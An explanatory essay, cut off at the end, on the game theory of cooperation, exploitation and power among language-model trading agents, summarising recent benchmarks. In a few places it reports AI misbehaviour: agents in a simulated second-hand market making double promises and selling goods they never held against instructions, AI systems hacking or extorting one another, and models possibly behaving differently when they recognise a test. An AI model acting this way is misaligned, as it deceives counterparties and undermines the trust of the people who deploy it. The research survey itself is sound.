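# Cooperation and Exploitation among AI Agents, and How the Distribution of Power Affects Them

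## Payoffs, shared and opposed interests, and power

AI agents are computer programs that act for a person or a company with little supervision. Most now run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and they can search for goods, exchange messages, make offers and pay. When two agents deal with each other, each can often gain either by cooperating or by taking advantage of the other. Which brings the larger gain depends on how far their interests agree and on what each can do to the other. Most of the terms for analyzing this come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

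Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, built a small market of 18 agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, and told each that its only goal was to maximise its own total payoff. Each agent could make only one of three goods, and had no use for that good itself. Making an item lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming an item of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. If two agents swap one item for one, each comes out 2 ahead. But an agent that receives an offer can also take the goods and send nothing back. The agent that made the offer is then down 1, while the cheat has gained 3 from what it consumed and still has its own item to offer to somebody else.

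Cheating can also pay in a simulation closer to a real second-hand market. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 100 agents buy, sell and haggle over goods from an eBay sample. A seller with one phone might promise it to one buyer for $200 and to another for $210. All five models tested tried such double promises, although the researchers had told them to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. When the researchers instructed 20 of the agents to exploit other traders, those agents' average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling things they had never held. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings from the same behaviour, assuming that any buyer who inspected a missing or misdescribed item would refuse it. The gain from exploitation nearly vanished, with agents earning $17.65 a week under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under exploitative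 ones. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports that earlier experiments repeatedly found market agents behaving worse when honesty was not the most profitable choice.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions to pursue an objective, and a payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves that objective. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses the standard formal definition, in which each agent has a function that assigns a payoff to every combination of actions the agents might take. An agent's payoff therefore depends on the others' actions as well as its own.

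Having payoffs does not make an agent selfish. If an agent raises money for a hospital, its payoffs measure the hospital's income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that when agents each rationally pursue their goals, whatever those goals are, they may all have less success than if they had not.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of actions from which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, and the Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no such improvement is possible. Agents can be stuck in an equilibrium even when a Pareto improvement is possible, because it may require more than one of them to change actions at once.

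### Shared, mixed and opposed interests

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have a common interest in passing safely. They pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they crash. If each driver gets 1 for passing and 0 for crashing, their payoffs are identical in every outcome. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn against confusing identical payoffs with similar objectives. Two agents may have similar objectives, but their interests conflict if both want a prize that only one can win.

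In a zero-sum situation, by contrast, one agent's gain always equals the others' combined loss. A $10 bet between agents A and B is zero-sum if both care only about money. Either A wins $10 and B loses $10, or the reverse, so no outcome is better than another for both.

Most dealings are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the classic game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. Suppose that if both choose Bach, A gets 2 and B gets 1; if both choose Stravinsky, A gets 1 and B gets 2; and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but A prefers the first and B prefers the second.

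### The donation game

Bach or Stravinsky contains a disagreement but no temptation to cheat. The donation game adds one. Each of two agents decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. An agent that pays cooperates, and an agent that does not pay defects. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are as follows, A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
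|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the two meet only once, so neither can respond later to what the other did. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Either way, A gets 1 more by defecting because it avoids the cost of cooperating. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. A can see this without knowing B's payoffs or character.

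The benefit b does not affect the comparison. Even if b were 300, A would still gain 1 by defecting. B is in the same position, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives them 0 each, although mutual cooperation would give them 2 each.

This makes the donation game a prisoner's dilemma, a two-agent game in which an agent's payoff is highest when it defects alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone (here 3, 2, 0 and −1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example involving trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, each loses 1 by giving and gains 3 by receiving, exactly as in the donation game. Barter has this payoff structure whenever nobody can enforce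 delivery. Ng and Shen's market differs in that only the agent that answers an offer can cheat, and the agents pay their production costs before they trade.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models on dilemmas in which agents meet only once, including a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other agent 2. They found defection throughout. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found much less uniform behavior across 25 models. Affonso's games ran for several rounds, usually ten in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation rates there ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

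The tenth round most resembles a single meeting, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from the prompts, because Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents selfish goals. The argument for defection holds for an agent whose actual payoffs match the table. A model that cooperates in the last round may value something the table leaves out, or it may not be doing the calculation, and Affonso's data cannot be used to tell which.

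### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. The researchers demonstrated this by training one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, so the two learned to yield to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

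Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that lies off the Pareto frontier. This includes wars, lawsuits and the gradual depletion of a shared fishery. It also includes mutual defection in the donation game, even though neither agent has attacked the other. Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of people or agents outside the group, as when sellers jointly hold prices above the competitive level. Hammond and colleagues exclude zero-sum situations in which someone might wish for cooperation, because no agent can gain in them without an equal loss elsewhere.

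One outcome of the donation game fits none of these categories. When A defects and B cooperates, A gets 3 and B gets −1. Unless the agents can also make side payments, any change that helps B makes A worse off, so the outcome is on the Pareto frontier and is not a conflict by Hammond and colleagues' definition. But B has clearly lost out, and what A has done is exploitation.

### Degrees of exploitation

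Exploitation means gaining at another agent's expense. Its mildest form is betraying a partner's cooperation. Suppose that in a market like Ng and Shen's, an agent hands over one item in return for a promise of two, but receives only one. The agent gains 2 instead of the 5 it expected. It has been cheated, but it is still better off than if it had never met its partner.

Exploitation is worse when it leaves the partner with less than it would have had with no dealings at all. The lone cooperator in the donation game ends at −1, when it could have had 0 by staying away. Betrayal always brings a net loss in this game, but over a longer relationship one can occur without the other. An agent that foresees such a loss can protect itself by refusing to deal. The most severe degree is force, which refusal cannot prevent because the exploiter takes what it wants without any agreement.

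An unequal bargain splits the surplus from a deal unevenly. The surplus is what the agents can produce together beyond what they would get apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a television whose owner would accept as little as $50 and whose buyer would pay up to $100. The surplus is $50, and a price of $75 splits it evenly.

The entry then describes a worker who produces $10 an hour, needs $2 to subsist, has no other options, and is paid $3. The employer keeps $7 of the $8 surplus. Many philosophers would call this exploitation, because they use the word to mean taking unfair advantage of someone, even if that person gains from the deal. Under the narrower definition it is not exploitation, because the worker is $1 better off than without the job and the employer has broken no promise and used no force.

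The narrower definition is better here for two reasons. First, calling a division unfair requires a standard of fair shares, and philosophers disagree about which standard is right. Second, the incentives differ, since a worker who gains $1 has a reason to accept, while an agent that expects −1 has a reason to walk away. However, the definition classes a seller who charges a lost desert hiker $1,000 for a bottle of water as only a hard bargainer, which most philosophers would think too lenient.

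AI agents can reach lopsided deals without any cheating. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded employees' belongings in several parallel versions of one market. The same seller's broken bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented the seller, and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. If the owner would have accepted less than $38, both sales left the owner better off, but the weaker agent secured $27 less of the surplus.

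### Sources of power

Power is an agent's ability to affect what others get, to do well without them, or to take from them. An agent can have any one of these abilities without the rest.

Agents have control over each other's payoffs even in the donation game, where each agent's choice changes the other's payoff by 3 and its own by only 1. Ng and Shen made this kind of power explicit in one version of their market, in which an agent could give up 1 unit of utility to destroy 3 of another agent's. Each such punishment removes 4 units from the market. Honest agents in that version finished with a cumulative score of 685, against 1,209 in the version where agents could only talk. Ng and Shen think agents left the punishing to others. They ran each version only once, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

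An agent's outside option is what it gets if no agreement is reached, and a good one is a less overt form of power. *If all trade is voluntary then what is exploitation* describes a thought experiment in which two people can have a pie if both press a button, and one of them is starving. The other demands 90% of the pie and can credibly threaten to refuse anything less, because they need the pie less. Workers with no other options accept low wages for the same reason. But a good outside option only lets an agent refuse a deal, so it can't make the other side accept less than that side would get without one.

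Refusing to trade doesn't protect an agent from others that can seize what it has. Hammond and colleagues describe AI systems that might hack one another to cut off resources or operating capacity, or threaten to do so to extort concessions. An agent that can do this successfully doesn't need the other's consent and may have nothing to offer in trade.

Dominance is a distribution of power in which one agent can impose outcomes on all the others, and parity is one in which no agent can impose outcomes on the rest. Agents at parity can still be quite unequal, since one with a much better outside option may take most of a surplus without being able to force a deal on anyone. The two agents in the donation game are at parity because each can withhold 3 from the other but neither can make the other donate.

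## When repeated dealings make cooperation pay

In a single donation game, A's ability to withhold 3 from B gives B no reason to donate, because B has already chosen by the time A learns what B did. If the two may meet again, A can make its next donation depend on whether B donated last time. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity, and it can make cooperation the better choice even for an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

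### The threshold for reciprocity

Let w be the continuation probability, the chance that two agents who have just met will meet again. Suppose agent B plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates with agent A until A defects, and then defects in every later meeting.

If A always cooperates, it gets b − c now, the same again with probability w, the same a third time with probability w², and so on. These terms add up to

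(b − c)(1 + w + w² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − w).

If A defects at the first meeting, it gets b. B gives nothing from then on, so A's best reply is to give nothing either, and every later meeting is worth 0. The betrayal is therefore worth b in total. Cooperation is at least as good when

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c ≥ b − wb, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b. A gains nothing by delaying betrayal, since A faces the same prospects at every meeting.

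With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is w = 1/3. Two agents meet 1/(1 − w) times on average, so an average of one and a half meetings is enough. At w = 0.8, lasting cooperation is worth 10 to A, while a betrayal is worth 3. At w = 0.2, lasting cooperation is worth only 2.5, so A does better to defect at once. The size of the benefit made no difference to A's choice in a single meeting, but when meetings may repeat, a larger benefit lowers the threshold. If b were 300 and c stayed at 1, a 1-in-300 chance of meeting again would be enough.

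Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, punishes less harshly than grim trigger but has the same threshold for cooperation. An agent that defects once against it saves c now and loses b at the next meeting, which happens with probability w. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when wb is at least c.

Repetition does not guarantee cooperation. If B defects no matter what, A loses 1 whenever it cooperates and gets nothing back, so permanent defection by both is an equilibrium at every value of w. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that enough repetition can sustain any outcome that is better for every agent than an equilibrium of the single game, but that unconditional defection by everyone remains an equilibrium.

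Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose A thinks B is either a grim-trigger player or an agent that always defects. At w = 0.8, cooperating in the first round gets A 10 against the grim-trigger player and −1 against the defector, while defecting gets 3 and 0. Cooperating is therefore worth the risk if A thinks the chance that B is a grim-trigger player is at least 1/8. At w = 0.5 the chance must be at least 1/2, and at w = 1/3 A must be certain. So c/b is the lowest continuation probability at which cooperation can be worthwhile, and an agent that is unsure whether its partner will reciprocate needs a higher one.

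### Last rounds, mistakes and hidden cheating

The derivation assumes that neither agent knows which round will be the last. If both know it will be the tenth, both defect in that round because neither can be punished afterwards. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It doesn't apply to many relationships because, as the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* notes, few economies have a known end date.

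People don't follow the argument all the way either. Affonso cites experiments in which 10% to 20% of people still cooperated in the final round. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 play one another for exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected only in the last round, and the other four cooperated throughout. Defecting only in the last round does little damage. In the donation game, two players who did so would still have earned 18 each over the first nine rounds, compared with nothing if both had defected in every round.

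Mistakes can do more harm. If both agents mean to cooperate but each donation has a 5% chance of failing to arrive, a pair using grim trigger has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of getting through ten meetings without a permanent breakdown. Tit-for-tat recovers better but still poorly, because after one lost donation the agents take turns punishing each other, and each averages 1 per meeting instead of 2 until another mistake changes the pattern.

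The usual remedy is some forgiveness, which *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes as an improvement on strict tit-for-tat, but too much invites exploitation. If B forgives a defection with probability g, A loses only w(1 − g)b by defecting, so at w = 0.8 B can forgive up to about 58% of defections before A gains by defecting. In Pal and colleagues' baseline test, Llama 3.3 came close to this kind of strategy, cooperating in 13 of 50 trials after its partner had exploited it, while GPT-4o played grim trigger.

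The threshold also rises when cheating is hard to detect. Suppose B notices a defection only with probability d, perhaps because the quality of what A delivers is hard to check. Defecting still saves A 1 for certain, but A now loses all future cooperation, worth 2w/(1 − w), only with probability d. The threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/(1 + 2d). If B catches half of all defections, w has to be at least 1/2, and if it catches a tenth, at least 0.83. Better inspection can therefore make up for fewer expected future dealings. In Wang and colleagues' second-hand market, buyers who inspected goods and refused bad ones would have removed nearly all the gain from cheating, even without later punishment.

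### Reputation, contracts and mediation

In a large market, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. Reputation can then take the place of repeated dealings with one partner, because if A defects against B, someone else may refuse to help A. Suppose A will deal with another agent with probability w, and that agent learns what A did last time with probability r and refuses to help if it learns that A defected. Defecting saves A c but loses it wrb on average, so A does at least as well by cooperating when wr is at least c/b. In the running example, with w = 0.8, the next partner has to know what A did at least about 42% of the time.

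This needs accurate records, identities that a cheat cannot discard, and agreement on how to read the records. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a social norm into an action rule, for how to treat agents with a given reputation, and an assessment rule, for how an action changes the reputation of whoever took it. Simple systems go wrong in the assessment rule. If they record only actions, an agent that refuses to help a known cheat looks like a cheat too, because refusing is also a defection.

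Tewolde and colleagues use a norm called standing to deal with this. Every agent starts out good and becomes bad only by defecting against a good partner. To apply the norm, an agent needs its partner's record, the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on back to the start.

A contract works even if the agents never deal with anyone again. Suppose A and B agree that if only one of them cooperates, the defector pays the cooperator 2. A lone defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1 and a lone cooperator gets −1 + 2 = 1. If B cooperates, A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Cooperation is now the dominant choice, as it would be with any payment above c. If both cooperate, neither pays the other anything.

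A payment contract works only if someone can verify what each agent did and collect the payment, and if the payment is worth something to the agent that receives it. All parties also have to accept the contract beforehand. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier proof that one-sided promises to pay don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Talk alone doesn't either, because defection stays dominant whatever the agents have said to each other.

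A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision. In the donation game, the mediator can announce that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and at most 0 by playing for itself. If B doesn't delegate, A loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator defects for A. The scheme needs no payments or future meetings, but both agents have to trust the mediator to carry out its plan, and the mediator has to see who has delegated.

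None of these arrangements guarantees a fair or socially useful result. A partner in a long relationship may use it to extort an unequal share, and sellers can use the same reciprocity that sustains honest trade to maintain a price cartel.

### Which mechanisms work for language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared all of these mechanisms in their CoopEval benchmark, using four games. In their prisoner's dilemma, b is 2 and c is 1, so the threshold is 1/2. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. The seller with the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2, so each has reason to undercut the other until both charge $2. The public goods game has three players, who each decide whether to contribute to a pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally among all three, including those who put nothing in. The trust game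 pairs an investor, who decides whether to hand over more money, with a business owner, who decides whether to share the returns.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and had the models play one another in every combination. Under repetition and reputation, w was 0.8 and agents saw the last three rounds. Under mediation and contracts, the agents drafted the proposals and voted on them.

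In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures are shares of the available gain, so they don't measure how often the agents cooperated.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
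| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which the models that earned more became more common. With no mechanism, this selection drove out the most cooperative agents, mainly GPT-4o, which had cooperated about half the time in three of the games. With repetition, mediation or contracts it had the opposite effect and brought the population close to full cooperation. (The researchers could not run it for reputation, where partners change every round.)

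In theory, all the mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation sustain cooperation equally well, in the sense that no agent would gain by deviating at any point. The large differences in practice probably reflect how much reasoning each mechanism requires. Once a good contract is in force, cooperating is the best move whatever the others do, so an agent doesn't have to predict their behavior. Under repetition, an agent has to think about how its partner will respond. This is harder with three players, because an agent that withholds its contribution to punish a free-rider also punishes the other contributor. That may be why repetition did so much worse in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

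Reputation did worst. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, and results were worse with longer records. Tewolde and colleagues gave the agents no rule for assessing partners, so each agent judged independently. The result therefore isn't evidence against reputation systems that do the judging for agents by labeling others good or bad, as many review systems do.

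Contracts involve payments, so they can also shift the surplus from one agent to another, a drawback that the overall averages don't show. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The figures varied widely between runs, so the exact sizes mean little, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

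### Do models cooperate because it pays?

In their written reasoning in CoopEval, models mostly appealed to their own payoffs. But that reasoning may not be what drives their choices, so a better test is to change the incentives and see whether their behavior changes accordingly.

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) notes that the continuation probability affects human cooperation in repeated games more than anything else does, but that earlier experiments found language models largely unresponsive to it. When Pal and colleagues varied this probability from 0.99 down to 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less at lower values, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't change.

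This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent that calculated perfectly might also have cooperated at every value of w tested. The payoffs in that experiment were 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for betrayal and 1 for mutual defection, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever w is at least 1/2. All the values tested were at or above that threshold. Tewolde and colleagues, who found little difference between 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, also tested no values below the threshold. An informative test would include such values.

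*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such case, with the same payoffs and a 75% chance that the game would end after each round. A Gemini model decided to start by cooperating because it expected the match to last four rounds, when the true average is 1.33. Its reasoning was otherwise sensible, because over four expected rounds, cooperation with a grim-trigger partner would be worth 12 and betrayal 8. At the true average length, cooperation is worth 4 and betrayal 5.33.

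*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a fixed habit. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool holds less than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe wipes out everything the players have kept with probability p. When p is below 1/2, the group does best on average if nobody contributes. When p is above 1/2, it does best if the pool reaches exactly 120, for instance with 20 units from each player. When p is zero, there is no catastrophe to prevent, so contributing costs the player units and helps nobody.

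With six copies of one model in each group, four of the five models contributed even at zero risk. On average, Grok 4.20 gave 37.4 units, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 20.9, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 20.0 and Qwen3-235B gave 18.0. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing at zero risk but about 20 units at every positive risk level. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

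The models may have taken the target as their assignment, because the prompt said the group "must" reach it and never said what the player wanted. When Huynh and colleagues removed the loaded wording, most models still contributed. They then added a sentence saying that only the player's own cash mattered. With that goal explicit, Claude Haiku's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4, though Grok still gave 36.7.

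With the same selfish goal and a 10% risk, Claude Haiku and Gemini again contributed about 20 units, even though keeping everything was worth 36 on average and contributing a fair share left 20. Extreme risk aversion could explain this, but these models, like GPT-5.6 Luna, had mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked them separately which option earned more. Under this goal, only Luna changed its contributions much with the risk, from 7.7 units at 10% to 20.1 at 90%.

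The source of this habit is less certain. Huynh and colleagues hypothesize that training may teach models to contribute their share unless told otherwise. Affonso's comparison of 25 models gives this some support. All of them faced the same payoffs, and which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four largest models all had cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5%. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Since the payoffs were identical, differences this large must come from the models themselves, most likely from their training.

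Models can also defect out of habit. When Pal and colleagues added an instruction to maximize one's own points, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always, which is a poor way to maximize points against a partner that reciprocates. Instructions also affect group loyalty. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, found that combining repeated play with rivalry between teams raised cooperation in two of three small models, but the team versions also changed the agents' stated goal to include the team's score.

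The experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right. Incentives clearly matter, since the same models, instructed to be selfish, raised their share of the available gain from 7% to 59% when Tewolde and colleagues let them meet repeatedly. But the models seem to react much more to the kind of situation they are in than to the exact payoffs, so they may keep cooperating after it stops benefiting them, or defect when cooperation would benefit them more.

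An agent's habits can also hurt its group. In the collective-risk game, Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units a round and then nothing in the tenth, whether or not the pool had reached the target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Agents that are all copies of one model can fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, even though they could talk to each other, which sharply cut their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures for this game, so it is unclear how often this happened. Reciprocity normally works by making a defector worse off than if it had cooperated. If both agents defect at once, neither gains the extra payoff from defecting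 against a cooperator, and two grim-trigger players would then get 0 in every later round.

Similarity between agents could also help. An agent that knows its partner will make the same choice is choosing between 2 each and 0 each, so it should cooperate. Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperate more with apparent copies because they expect the copies' choices to match their own. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs.

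### What toy games can and cannot show

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) studied agents that learned by trial and error in two small video games. In both, greater capability made agents better at whatever the game rewarded. In Gathering, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. They fired more often when apples were scarce, and agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive. In Wolfpack, two agents hunted prey and earned more if both were nearby at the capture, and agents with larger networks hunted together more often.

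The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more experiments of this kind are unlikely to show how advanced agents will behave. Simple games leave out most of what matters in real dealings, but in complicated ones it is hard to tell a cooperative agent from a merely competent one. Language models are sensitive to wording and have probably encountered the prisoner's dilemma in training. They may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. And an agent that isn't good at pursuing goals may cooperate only because it fails to notice that it could gain by defecting. Its cooperation would then give false reassurance about more capable successors.

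The foundation proposes studying agents' properties one at a time. Researchers would work out how a property affects dealings between agents, and separately use many different tasks to measure how strongly a given agent has that property. The foundation's list includes how an agent discounts the future, whether it keeps commitments that work to its disadvantage, whether it punishes those who break norms, and how easily others can exploit it. It accepts that leaving out or misdefining an important property could undermine the results, and it would still use simulations to check predictions.

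Most of the criticism seems right about cooperation rates. A 71.5% cooperation rate in a ten-round game is a poor guide to what a model will do as a purchasing agent, especially since one sentence in the prompt can cut contributions from 20 units to almost none. The criticism that models have weak strategic ability now applies to some models more than others. Gemini 3 Pro switched to defection in exactly the last round, which suggests a good grasp of the incentives, but several models in the collective-risk game did show weak strategic ability.

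Toy games are more useful when an experimenter changes one incentive and the correct response is known. If a model gives up some of its payoff to prevent a catastrophe that has no chance of happening, the complexity of the task can't explain the mistake. Toy games can also show which mechanisms are too difficult for current models, although this may change as models improve. Whatever the experiments show, the threshold c/b holds for any agent whose payoffs match the table and who can expect its partner to stop cooperating if it defects.

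The two approaches could be combined. Suppose tests on unrelated tasks find that an agent values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. Its threshold in the donation game should then rise from 0.33 to 0.37, because it discounts payoffs by a further 10% for each round of delay. Running the game against a partner known to reciprocate, with w at 0.2 and again at 0.6, would show whether the agent defects at the lower value and cooperates at the higher one.

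## Why zero-sum objectives remove the reason to cooperate

Repetition, contracts and mediators help in the donation game because the agents together gain 4 by cooperating. When two agents' objectives are directly opposed, nothing they do can raise their combined payoff, so there is no joint gain for these arrangements to protect.

### Why two opposed agents cannot both gain

Suppose the payoffs of agents A and B add up to the same number k in every outcome. If A gets more in one outcome than in another, B gets less by the same amount, so no outcome is better for both agents than another. Randomizing between outcomes doesn't change this, because the agents' average payoffs also add up to k.

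The situation is zero-sum when the agents' payoffs always add up to 0, but the argument works for any constant total k. Two agents dividing $100 have interests as opposed as those of two agents betting $10 against each other, provided that each cares only about its own dollars and the total stays at $100 whatever they do.

Suppose A promises to play in a way that would raise B's payoff. Keeping the promise lowers A's payoff by the same amount, and anything B offers in return lowers B's payoff by as much as it raises A's. An enforceable contract doesn't help, because payments between the two leave their total payoff at k. A contract that gives A more than it would otherwise get therefore gives B less, and B won't sign.

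In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which establishes what each agent can expect to get without cooperating. Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value, v. Agent A has a strategy, possibly a random one, that earns it at least v on average whatever agent B does, and B has a strategy that holds A to at most v on average whatever A does.

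Suppose A and B settle their $10 bet by each secretly choosing heads or tails, and A wins if the choices match. If A always chose heads, B could win every time by choosing tails. If A chooses by tossing a fair coin, it wins half the time whatever B does, and B can limit A to that result by tossing a coin too. The value of the game is therefore 0. B could not do better even if A announced that it was going to toss a coin.

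The theorem means that the two agents have nothing to bargain over. A can secure v on its own and B can secure −v, and these add up to 0, which is the total payoff available to them. In the donation game, each agent can secure only 0 on its own, but together they can reach a total of 4.

Repeated interaction doesn't give agents with opposed interests a reason to cooperate either. Reciprocity works because B can treat A worse after A defects than before. In a zero-sum game, B's best strategy for itself already limits A to v, the value of the game, so B can't punish A more harshly for defecting.

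The theorem doesn't guarantee that real agents will find these strategies. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) points out that the value is a poor guide to games like chess, which are too complicated to compute. A strong chess player can expect to beat a weak one, but no agreement about the result could benefit them both.

### The shared and opposed parts of a game

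Most situations fall somewhere between identical and opposed interests, and Kalai and Kalai give a simple way to separate the two. Any two-player game is the sum of a shared part, in which both players get the same payoff, and an opposed part, which is zero-sum. The shared part of an outcome is the average of the two payoffs. A's opposed part is half of A's payoff minus B's, and B's is the negative of that. For the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, this gives:

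| Outcome | Shared part (each) | Opposed part (A's) | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only B defects | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| Only A defects | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A cooperates, both agents gain 1 in the shared part, and A loses 2 to B in the opposed part. A's payoff therefore changes by 1 − 2 = −1, the cost of donating, and B's by 1 + 2 = 3, the benefit. The temptation to defect comes entirely from the opposed part. If the agents could bind themselves to pool their payoffs and split them equally, only the shared part would remain and both would cooperate.

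Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two players should agree to if they can make binding agreements and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and if they choose the same place they divide the customers equally. Each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the first seller went to the beach and the second to the airport.

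The best shared payoff is therefore $340 each. In the opposed part, the first seller can secure $100 because its margins are higher. Adding this to the first seller's share and subtracting it from the second's gives them $440 and $240. To reach this split, the first seller goes to the beach, earns $600 and pays the second $160 to go to the airport, where the second earns another $80. Each ends up $140 better off than if both had gone to the beach.

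In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. No outcome gives them more to share than any other, so a settlement gives each side only what it could have secured alone.

The split requires payoffs in a common unit, such as money. The settlement also requires binding agreements, payments between the players, and players who care only about their average winnings, not about risk. Without binding agreements, the two agents in the donation game defect if they meet only once, even though they still have a shared part worth pursuing.

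### Wanting to be ahead

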